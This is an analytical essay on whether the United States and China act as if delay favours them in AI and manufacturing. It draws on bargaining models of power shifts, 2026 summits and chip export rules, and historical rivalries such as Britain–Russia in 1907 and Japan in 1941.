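Conversion could also help the United States if AI and robots made up for its shortage of factories and factory workers. China now has a little over twice the American share of world manufacturing. To catch up in nine years, American output would have to grow about 9 percent a year faster than Chinese output.

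AI that helped American and Chinese factories equally would not close the manufacturing gap between the two countries. If it raised factory output by 10 percent in both, the United States would gain the equivalent of 1.5 percent of today's world manufacturing and China 3.2 percent. The ratio of their output would stay the same and the absolute gap would widen. To close the gap, AI would have to help American factories much more than Chinese ones, or reach them much sooner.

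There is little sign of either so far. If American robot installations kept growing as fast as they did in 2025, the United States would need about 34 years to catch up with China, even if the Chinese market grew only at the low end of the industry's forecast.

Chinese factories also have easier access to robots. Rhodium reports that Chinese companies make up an estimated 63 percent of the supply chain for humanoid robots and supply most of the motors, sensors and batteries. According to Morgan Stanley, Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot would cost $46,000 with Chinese components and $131,000 without them. A humanoid robot may also need around 1,000 simple chips, and China already accounts for 40 percent of the world's production of older chip types.

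Robot makers in Shenzhen and Shanghai work close to their suppliers and can swap parts and test new designs quickly, as the drone maker DJI did before it came to dominate its market. Each working robot can also produce data for training the next version. China's government supports this by reserving radio frequencies for factories, where wireless robots need fast, reliable connections, and its industry ministry has published more than 560 examples of industrial uses.

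The best argument for the United States is that its expensive labour makes automation more worthwhile. Suppose a robot replaces one worker, who costs $80,000 a year in the United States and $20,000 in China. Ignoring upkeep, a $131,000 robot built without Chinese parts pays for itself in about 20 months in the United States, while a $46,000 robot takes more than two years in China. American firms would therefore have good reason to automate even at the higher price, if manufacturers could build enough robots. American and allied firms also lead in the advanced chips and software that robots will need to work on their own.

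But Chinese factories can benefit from AI before robots are as capable as people. They can add AI to the two million robots they already have, using models a few months behind the best. American manufacturers would more often have to build the factory first.

AI companies could also help by ordering enough equipment to make new factories worth building. Rhodium suggests they could guarantee purchases of germanium from a small network of producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium. Demand for transformers and generators could justify new factories in heavier industry, but Japan and South Korea are already expanding production of both. Much of the industrial recovery that American AI companies pay for may therefore happen in allied countries. That production would help the United States in a long rivalry only as long as the alliances held.

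## Whether Washington and Beijing act as if waiting pays

A government that expects its bargaining position to improve should behave differently from one that expects it to worsen. The table shows what the bargaining model predicts for each.

| Choice | Government that expects to rise | Government that expects to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and warning channels | Accepts them | Accepts them |
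| Short, renewable deals | Prefers them | Takes them if it can get nothing longer |
| Permanent limits | Refuses them at today's balance of power | Proposes them and offers something in return |
| Leverage it has today | Can afford to hold it back | Trades it for lasting terms or uses it now |

Talks therefore reveal little about whether a government expects to gain by waiting. Its choices about permanent limits and the use of leverage reveal more, especially when it has to give something up. Xi gave up nothing by saying that time was on China's side, so his remark is also weak evidence.

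Each government could also expect to gain in one domain and lose in another. It would then seek lasting terms only where it expected to lose. If both expect to rise overall, neither should be in a hurry to reach lasting terms.

### Geneva and Peru

At a summit in Woodside, California, in 2023, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. A large American delegation went to Geneva the next year to follow up. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, said Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

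China refused limits and asked the United States to stop slowing Chinese growth, as a rising state would, but a state that was falling behind would also want more chips. There is better evidence that Beijing did not think it was falling behind, because its negotiators treated the danger from frontier models as theoretical. If Beijing had thought it was losing a decisive race, it would have had good reason to propose lasting limits on the models that American labs were best placed to build.

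Sullivan's explanation is that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, and cared more about spreading AI through their economy. In the net trajectory formula, that means giving AI a low weight. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some Chinese lab leaders have said they may never catch up.

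The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has often won concessions by saying it was behind, for example when it joined the World Trade Organization. So a government can gain by exaggerating its weakness as well as its strength, which makes official statements even less reliable evidence.

In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement is framed as a lasting limit, but it does not slow either country's AI development or reduce its access to chips, so a government could agree to it whether it expected to gain or lose power.

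### Three summits in 2026

At first, the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing these talks. Shortly before the May summit in Beijing, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win by going faster. A government that expected its lead to compound would reason this way. Alarm in both capitals over Mythos then led officials to discuss an emergency channel. The summit produced the protocol on non-state actors, which Bessent credited to the American lead.

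On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Beijing may prefer to discuss AI alongside trade, where its control of minerals gives it more leverage.

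Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November". Neither commits either country to build less. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

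The two governments have made slow but real progress since then. In a November speech, Bessent said they also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Defence officials held the first meeting of a crisis-communication group on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023. Agreeing to such a channel is a weak commitment because either side can drop it at any time.

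The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added an understanding that humans must make major military decisions. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has said what counts as a major operation. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

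None of the summits limited how capable either country's AI may become or how much compute it may have. We would expect this if both governments preferred delay, but one reluctant government would be enough to prevent a permanent settlement. To find out what each government believes, we have to look at choices it made alone.

### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November, the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict Chinese firms from renting American chips in other countries. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS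 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If China lost all of this, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about 1.7 times as high. By the earlier rule of thumb, that would lengthen the American lead by about 2.4 months, to roughly nine months. Chinese firms could not easily avoid the rule by renting in small amounts, because a third of the 8.8 million H100s the institute forecast for China in 2027 would fill nearly 4,000 data centres at the licence threshold.

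Either belief could lead to such a rule, since a rising United States would want to protect the source of its growth and a declining one would want to slow China while it still could. Washington's demands in return are better evidence of what it believes. If it expected its leverage over chips to fade, it would have good reason to trade that leverage for lasting terms soon. Instead, Bessent kept export controls out of the September talks, and the administration tightened them in November without demanding anything from Beijing.

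This suggests that Washington thinks its advantage in chips will last for some time. After Shenzhen, Bessent called China's chipmakers "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. But officials who wanted the lead only for security would act the same way, whether or not they expected it to last.

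### Chips that China did not buy

Chinese buyers ordered few H200 chips after Trump allowed their sale. Bessent said that China was trying to build up its own chip industry. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that Beijing also restricted imports of the H200, and that Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping the chip.

Beijing seems to have accepted slower AI progress now to help Chinese chipmakers, whose output may not matter much until the 2030s. This may be the best evidence that China acts as if waiting pays, because Chinese labs are short of compute, and a government that thought the next two years would decide the rivalry would probably take every chip it could get.

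However, Beijing gave up less than it seems by refusing H200s, because Chinese firms could rent better chips abroad. It may also have worried about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. Chinese customers also kept buying some Nvidia chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. If Nvidia offers H200s again and Beijing still refuses them after the new rule has made renting difficult, the case that Beijing is willing to wait will be much stronger.

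### Selling last year's lead

Trump said in Shenzhen that he would allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of chips, "in two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something newer by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quotes him as saying Blackwell would be obsolete in another year. In early December he said China should not get Nvidia's next two chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026).

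These remarks fit a policy of keeping China a fixed distance behind. Trump seems to think American companies can keep renewing the lead, but a lead that stays the same size gives a state no reason to postpone a settlement. If he expected the lead to compound, he would probably be more reluctant to let China have Blackwell chips in late 2028 or 2029, since Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. His term ends in January 2029, so he may not be the one to decide.

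Congress may decide sooner. By early December, the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines. The column argues that together the bills would write into law export controls that the president can now use in bargaining.

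A president who could not promise to relax export controls would have less to offer Beijing in exchange for permanent terms. The United States would then behave like a state that prefers delay, even if the president wanted to settle.

### A truce in short instalments

The trade truce is the clearest example of a short, renewable deal. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the truce's other terms, including tariff relief and a pause on further Chinese controls on rare earths, end on 10 January 2027.

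American officials should want a much longer guarantee if they expect to depend on Chinese minerals for years. Trump does not seem to expect this, since he told reporters in November that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a weak source that reproduces market commentary, calls this overly optimistic and puts China's share at 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of magnet production. Short extensions make sense if Trump believes his forecast, but if it is wrong, he is postponing a guarantee that would be easier to get now.

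China could have used its leverage in November. Its Commerce Ministry said the new chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. China could have retaliated just by letting the suspension of the minerals ban expire. Instead it extended the suspension several days early, and a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg in a report carried by Hindustan Times that China was "having some patience" and still had many options.

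A rising state would behave like this, because retaliation might provoke its rival while that rival was still strong. But the restraint lasted only about a week before the extension, and a two-month suspension leaves Beijing free to use the same leverage in January.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Officials have put off until then decisions on the future of the tariff truce and on planned tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports from each country. Another extension of a few months would fit the pattern so far. An offer by either government to trade chips for a long-term guarantee of mineral supplies would be the first clear sign that one of them wanted to fix the terms early.

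### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Domestic politics explains the timing of several decisions better than beliefs about power do. The chip rule followed Republican losses in the midterm elections and a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Both gave critics of China more influence. Xi also has reasons to want calm abroad, since the Communist Party holds its leadership congress in 2027 and investigators have just opened a case against a fourth member of the Politburo. But domestic politics cannot account for the whole pattern, because the Chinese position on export controls in Geneva dates from 2024 and Washington kept those controls out of the AI talks before the midterms.

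Distrust also leads to short deals. If each government expects the other to break a long agreement, neither will concede much to get one, even if it expects to decline. But a declining state that distrusted its rival would still have reason to use its advantages before they faded. The American chip rule could be an example, but China's decision to keep minerals flowing is harder to explain that way.

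A lack of verification is a good explanation for why there are no limits on frontier models. It is a much weaker explanation for why the two governments renew the minerals truce for only two months at a time, because customs officials can count gallium shipments.

The American government is also divided. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said in announcing the chip rule that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this unusual wording suggests disagreement between agencies. Zhou likewise said different American agencies had "different practices". If the agencies pursue different goals, their combined behaviour need not reflect a single forecast.

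In this case, though, Bessent was responsible for both halves of the policy. He runs the Treasury, which directed the chip rule, and leads the AI talks with China. He was offering Beijing a warning channel while his department tightened the controls that Beijing most resented. One would expect this from a government that wanted to lower the risk of an accident while keeping its lead.

Finally, the leaders may not think about long-run power at all. The administration allowed H200 sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, which is hard to explain if it thought chips decide the balance of power. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A leader who trusts a personal relationship may see no need for binding terms, whichever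 country is rising. This explanation is hard to rule out without records of what the two leaders say in private.

### When delay looks like an accident

In the working paper *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, Dong (2023) studies how a state should react when it cannot tell why talks with its rival are delayed. In his model, one state may be rising or static, and only that state knows which. A rising state wants to delay the talks until it has grown stronger, while a static state wants to settle now. But illness, elections or slow communication can also delay talks that both sides want. The other state sees the delay but not its cause, and has to decide whether to wait or attack.

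Suppose that state A gets 0.30 of the stakes under the status quo. Fighting is worth 0.35 to A and 0.50 to its rival, B. If A is rising, fighting will be worth 0.80 to A after a delay. Future payoffs have a weight of 0.8, and the chance that an accident delays the talks is 0.45. Dong uses these values in his figures, with the 0.80 payoff as one example of a large rise. B does best by attacking if it thinks A is more than about 44 percent likely to be rising.

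| B's estimate that A is rising | Estimate after an unexplained delay | B's response if it cannot tell why A delayed | If B can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | Waits, and a rising A grows safely | Peace, but A grows only if an accident delays the talks |
| 30% | 49% | Attacks | Peace, but A grows only if an accident delays the talks |
| 50% | 69% | Attacks | Attacks after any delay |

Uncertainty about the cause of a delay can therefore preserve peace or lead to an attack, depending on how suspicious B is initially. If B thinks A is probably static, a rising A can pass off its delays as ordinary and finish rising in peace. If B is moderately suspicious, it attacks after delays it would have tolerated had it known they were accidental.

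Dong illustrates this with two negotiations involving Japan. In 1903 Russian diplomats blamed bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays for their slow replies over Manchuria. Japan tolerated the delays for months, then concluded that Russia was buying time to build up its forces and went to war in 1904. In 1915 China's foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, drew out talks on Japan's Twenty-One Demands by citing his poor health and serving tea and cigarettes at long meetings, while Chinese diplomats leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. Japan did not suspect that China's position was about to improve, and had to drop its harshest demands. Dong picked these two cases to illustrate the model, so they cannot show how often states behave this way.

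In a longer version of the model, where a rising state's growth may take many periods, each further delay usually makes B more suspicious. Suppose B starts with a 10 percent estimate that A is rising, and a rising state has a 20 percent chance of completing its rise in each period. If accidents cause delay 45 percent of the time, B's estimate climbs to 16, 26, 38 and then 53 percent over four delays. If accidents cause delay 90 percent of the time, it falls to about 6 percent after four delays, because B also sees that A's power has not yet risen.

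The US–China case is closer to the second example. Elections, distrust and the lack of verification would probably have kept even a government that expected no change in its power from concluding a permanent AI settlement in the past two years. Another year without one should therefore hardly change either side's estimate of what the other expects. Dong's model also assumes that the rise is hidden and that only one side wants to stall. Here each government can follow the other's AI models, factories and spending, and Washington is quite open about wanting to stay ahead. Both may also prefer to wait.

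One way to tell whether a delay is deliberate is to see what happens when an obstacle is removed. In Geneva the Chinese side objected to export controls. Once Bessent left them out, Beijing accepted an incident channel within a week, which suggests the objection was more than a pretext, at least for an agreement that required little. The next chance to test this will come after the party congress in 2027. If Beijing still offers only two-month extensions then, Xi's need for calm before the congress will no longer be a good explanation.

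### How much the record reveals

Neither government has acted as if it urgently needed permanent terms. Washington has not offered to trade its chip controls for a lasting settlement. Beijing has not used its full leverage over minerals and, according to accounts of the Geneva talks, did not seek lasting limits on American models. Because neither has tried hard to secure its weak side for the long term, this behavior fits two optimistic governments somewhat better than two that each expect to gain in one domain and lose in the other.

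Beijing's refusal of H200s is stronger evidence of a belief that waiting pays than anything the two presidents signed, though industrial policy is also a plausible explanation for the refusal. We also cannot tell from the record whether a government expects to rise or only expects to hold its position and sees no better deal. Private offers may have gone further than public ones. Historians could read Japanese diplomats' correspondence to learn what Tokyo believed in 1915, but nobody outside the two governments can yet read the equivalent records for 2026.

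## How such rivalries have ended, and which bargains remain open

Historians can read the internal records of several older rivalries, so we can compare what those governments did with how they expected the balance of power to change. Statistics covering many wars help less. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) notes that in one important study, the expected speed of a power shift predicted conflict but explained less than 1 percent of the variation. In the three cases below, the rivals' strengths moved in opposite directions for at least part of the time.

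### Britain and Russia in Central Asia

After losing the Crimean War in 1856, Russia expanded through Central Asia towards India, Britain's most important colony. Britain had the stronger navy and Russia the larger army. British ministers knew that Russia could not easily march a full army to India, but after the Indian rebellion of 1857 they feared that even a small force could shake British rule.

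Railways then brought the Russian army closer. The line reached Tashkent in 1898, and Russia planned to extend it to the Afghan border. A British War Office study of 1907 concluded that with a few more rail links Russia could send a "practically unlimited" number of men anywhere in the region. But the war with Japan in 1904–05 had weakened Russia, which lost much of its fleet, many soldiers and a great deal of money.

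British officials still expected Russia's position to improve with time. Lord Hamilton, the minister responsible for India, wrote that Britain would get worse terms the longer it delayed. Lord Curzon, the viceroy of India, thought an agreement was impossible, because a Russian government that knew its advantages would never limit its own expansion. Some ministers preferred war, which nearly broke out in October 1904 when Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank. The foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, ended the crisis by securing an apology and compensation.

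Britain made small concessions to Russia in 1873, 1885 and 1895, each over a single dispute. Edward Grey, Lansdowne's successor, called this policy "intolerable" because Britain gave way and still earned Russia's hostility. In 1907 he instead concluded a convention with Russia that covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran, about 3.5 million square kilometres in all. Russia promised not to seek a port on the Indian Ocean or build railways in the British sphere. It also dropped its plan for a railway to the Afghan border and made no further significant demands in Central Asia.

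A state that was simply rising would have put off a permanent settlement. Russia probably signed partly because it needed time to recover from its losses against Japan before it could use its railways.

The convention is an imperfect guide to a modern bargain. It lasted only until 1918, when the Soviet government renounced the tsar's treaties, so nobody can tell whether it would have survived Russia's recovery. Both governments were also worried about Germany, though historians disagree about how much that mattered. They settled their quarrel largely at the expense of other countries. *Beyond the 'Great Game'*, a study of the second Anglo-Afghan War, criticises the assumption that the European powers were the only ones acting in the region and that each had a coherent strategy. It argues that Russia set off that war by accident, by hastily trying to put pressure on Britain.

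### Japan and the United States in 1941

In the late 1930s Japan's navy was gaining on that of the United States, a country with far more industry. The naval treaty of 1922 had limited Japan to 60 percent of American tonnage in the largest warships. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, and by late 1941 its fleet was about 70 percent the size of the American one. But American steel output was more than ten times Japan's, and in July 1940 Congress began to turn that output into sea power by voting to expand the navy by about 70 percent.

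The table shows where Japanese naval planners forecast this would lead, and the second row gives their forecast as Japan's share of the two fleets.

| | End of 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese fleet as a percentage of the American | 70 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Japan's share of the two fleets | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The Japanese and American governments agreed that the United States was rising. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned his prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in a longer war. American commanders asked President Roosevelt for more time to reinforce the Philippines.

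The decline in the table may not have been enough to cause a war. Suppose Japan's chance of winning equaled its share of the fleets. With the values used earlier (δ at 0.9 and war costing each side 0.05 of the stakes per period), the three-year fall from 0.41 to 0.23 does not meet the condition for a preventive attack, because the left side is 0.52 and the right side is 0.64.

But in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil that Japan's fleet depended on. Japan had about two years of reserves. If running out of fuel would have cut its chance of winning to 0.10 after two years, the left side rises to 0.69, and Japan attacks. Washington meant the embargo to restrain Japan, but in this calculation it made Japan's expected decline steep enough to cause an attack.

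A short deal might have delayed war between Japan and the United States. In November 1941 Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil again. American officials drafted a similar three-month arrangement, which suited the United States, a rising state that wanted to delay. They dropped it after objections from China, which was fighting Japan and feared being abandoned. Japan attacked less than two weeks later.

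The parallel with today fails in several ways. Japan's navy could not sail for long without American oil, but China's can sail without American chips. Washington's rule on rented chips adds perhaps two or three months to China's lag in AI, a much smaller blow than the loss of a fleet's fuel. Japan also had no growing strength to offset its decline at sea, whereas China has its growing industry. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons then, so Japanese leaders could hope that the United States would tire of the war and negotiate.

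### The American atomic advantage

From 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The United States still had the advantage in June 1950, with nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg called this advantage a "wasting asset" in the title of an article, because it would lose value as the Soviet Union caught up.

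Some Americans saw a case for preventive war, as the bargaining model predicts a declining state will. According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, air power theorists saw a great advantage in attacking first, because no defence could stop every bomber. A roundtable on H-Diplo, a network for diplomatic historians, reports Trachtenberg's view that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars have thought.

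Yet the United States did not attack. Many Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting a war, and victory was far from certain. In May 1949 a committee had told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The United States rearmed instead. In April 1950 the strategy paper NSC-68 proposed a huge military build-up. *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg 1999) argues that NSC-68 aimed to force the Soviet Union to retreat without fighting, and that most people wrongly remember it as a defensive plan. The government decided to rearm in late 1950, after the Korean War began, but the military balance took two years to change. By then Truman was about to leave office. His successor, Eisenhower, cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 the United States had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

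The U.S. position followed a path with a peak, as in the earlier example. The United States was losing its atomic lead while gaining from rearmament, so it was probably strongest between about 1952 and 1954. The officials who had planned to bargain from strength were out of power when that time came. A plan to wait for a longer AI lead in 2028 runs the same risk, because the next president takes office in January 2029.

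The two superpowers reached no general settlement in these years, but each respected the other's control of its own side of Europe. Trachtenberg thinks this balance was stable in principle, except that the Soviet Union could not accept a strong and independent West Germany. He attributes the danger of war more to that dispute than to the general clash between the two systems. If he is right, the United States and China could also avoid war without settling their whole rivalry, but they would have to manage the dispute over Taiwan.

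This comparison also has limits. AI is harder to measure than bombs and bombers, which governments could count. It is also a commercial product, which those weapons were not. China lags by about half a year in AI, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to copy the first bomb. The American economy also remained far larger than the Soviet one, so Washington did not have to fear losing economic weight at the same time.

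### One generous offer, repeated

The British case illustrates a model by Frendem and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of peace. Under appeasement, the declining state makes the smallest concessions that avoid war, while its rival keeps arming and asks for more. In a grand bargain, the declining state offers more than it has to and repeats the offer in every period, provided its rival stops arming. They classify Britain's concessions of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement and the convention of 1907 as a grand bargain.

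In the model, the stakes are worth 1 in each period and the declining state's chance of winning a war is p. In any period, the rising state can spend k on arms, which immediately lowers p by Δ, or use the money for something else. War costs the declining state c_D and the rising state c_R in every period.

Appeasement can cost more than war. A war now would end the rising state's need to pay for arms, so to keep the peace the declining state has to compensate it for arming in every period. If many rounds of arming lie ahead, the compensation adds up to more than the cost of a war, even when each shift in power is small. This is a separate argument that slow shifts can cause war.

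A grand bargain avoids both the war and the arms spending. It can work if the share x that the declining state keeps lies in this range:

p − c_D ≤ x ≤ p − Δ + c_R + (1 − δ)k

Below the lower limit, the declining state would rather fight. The upper limit exists because the rising state could cheat by spending k to arm once, which raises its chance of winning by Δ, and then fighting. Its share under the bargain must be worth at least as much as cheating.

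Suppose p is 0.60, Δ is 0.02, k is 0.15, both war costs are 0.05 and δ is 0.9. The declining state can then keep between 0.55 and 0.645 of the stakes.

The bargain also needs a credible threat of war, because the rising state could accept the generous terms and arm anyway. By the time the declining state notices, power has already shifted, and a war would not undo that. The declining state has a reason to fight only if it expects many more rounds of arming. In the example, the rising state can arm 30 times before its victory is certain, and the threat stays credible as long as at least 13 rounds remain. A declining state that waits too long can no longer enforce a grand bargain.

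Economic growth also limits the bargain. If a rival's economy makes it stronger without any decision to arm, p falls and the whole range falls with it. Agreed terms last only until the upper limit drops below them. The table shows how much room three possible offers leave.

| Share the declining state keeps | Gain over fighting, per period | Fall in p that the terms can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | none | 0.095 |
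| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.645 | 0.095 | none |

The most generous offer lasts longest, but if growth lowered p by 0.02 a year, even that offer would fail in the fifth year. Frendem and colleagues add that the declining state can spend resources to offset its rival's growth, for example by modernising its forces or finding new allies. Doshi's proposal for "allied scale" would do this for the United States.

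The threat of war is the weakest part of the model when both states have nuclear weapons. Fighting is worthwhile for the declining state only if δk is larger than c_D + c_R, so the arms race must cost more than the war. In the example, δk is 0.135 and c_D + c_R is 0.10, so the condition holds. If a war cost each state 0.26 of the stakes per period, arming would have to cost the rising state more than 0.58 of them. Frendem and colleagues find that a grand bargain can also hold when appeasement is better than war, but only under limited conditions.

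They also leave open whether a grand bargain with China would be wise. They quote a proposal by the political scientist Charles Glaser, under which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan and China would accept a lasting American military role in East Asia. Taiwan would bear much of the loss, as a third party did in 1907.

### When each state is declining on one dimension

The model has one rising state and one declining state. When the United States gains in AI and China gains in economic weight, each could be the declining state in part of the rivalry and would want the other to stop arming there. The following extension suggests that a bargain in which both stop could hold, though only over some kinds of power.

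Suppose the United States can gain by building AI weapons and China by building warships and missiles. Each round of arming costs k and shifts the balance by Δ toward the side that pays for it. If both keep arming, the shifts cancel out, each side's share stays at 0.50, and both waste k each round. Neither faces growing concessions, so neither has a credible reason to threaten war over a violation.

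They may not need one, because the threat of a renewed arms race can be enough. A government that broke the agreement would gain Δ in every period, since its rival could match its later rounds but not undo the first. But it would also pay k in every period to keep up in the race that followed. Mutual restraint therefore holds if k is larger than Δ, as it easily is when k is 0.15 and Δ is 0.02.

A two-sided bargain is difficult because much of what makes each country stronger also makes money. American companies develop frontier models, and Chinese firms build factories, to earn a profit. The net cost of this kind of "arming" is low and may be negative, so neither country would fear having to continue. A bargain could more plausibly cover weapons with little commercial value, such as missiles, warships and first-strike systems. Russia made a similar distinction after 1907, when it gave up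 a mainly strategic railway but kept building lines in Europe.

Commercial growth would still shift power while the agreement was in force. Under the projection Doshi cites, the US share of the two countries' combined manufacturing would fall by 0.10 by 2030. If economic power has half the weight, the net US share of power would fall by 0.05. The terms in the table above that left the declining state with 0.60 could not hold after such a fall unless American gains in AI offset it.

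In principle, states could also bargain over the growth. Chadefaux showed that trading the sources of future power can remove this cause of war. The 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis was such a trade, because the Soviet Union removed missiles that would have strengthened its bargaining position once they were ready. But Chadefaux's result assumes complete information, and it weakens if one state values the future more than the other, which is likely here. Removing a source of danger may also not be enough to prevent war. France pulled its troops back ten kilometres along the whole German border on 30 July 1914, and war still came within days.

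### Preventive attack over AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could dissuade a rival from attacking to stop American progress in AI. The rival would most fear a "decisive strategic advantage", an American lead so large that the United States could get what it wanted everywhere and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could ever provide this, but a government that believed it could might risk war. They use "restraint" to mean convincing that government that the United States would not threaten its survival even if it could.

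Promises are a weak form of reassurance. A commitment that looks like a large sacrifice today may be a small one for a country that AI has made much richer and stronger, and a government with benign intentions may change them or lose an election. Spending money to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive government would spend it just as willingly. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready to dominate.

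Patell and Guest think it is more promising for the United States to put up a deposit that it would lose by attacking. It could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips abroad add less to American power in a crisis, as we saw with data centres in India, but this weakness would make them useful as a guarantee. The hardest part is deciding how many chips would be enough, since a deposit that seems huge today could be trivial to a country with far more advanced AI. The United States might also be strong enough by then to take the chips back by force.

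Other measures would be easier to adopt but would reassure less. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, or narrow the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. Some of these steps could backfire. For example, a special rule for AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were close.

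A state can more easily demonstrate restraint if its rival is uncertain about the threat it faces. Chinese leaders may doubt that total dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them. They may also expect an American lead to be temporary because they will catch up in AI or gain other advantages. If the United States gains in AI while China gains in economic weight, the United States would therefore need to reassure China only until Chinese economic weight had changed the balance of power.

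The one-shift condition gives the probability of U.S. dominance above which China would attack. Suppose China's chance of winning a war is 0.50 now and would fall to zero if the United States achieved total dominance in the next period. If war costs each side 0.05 of the stakes, China attacks if it thinks dominance is more than about 32 percent likely. To think so, it would have to be almost 70 percent confident that each of the three doubts is wrong. If war costs each side 0.15, the threshold rises to about 74 percent, and if the cost exceeds roughly 0.21, China does not attack even if it is certain of U.S. dominance.

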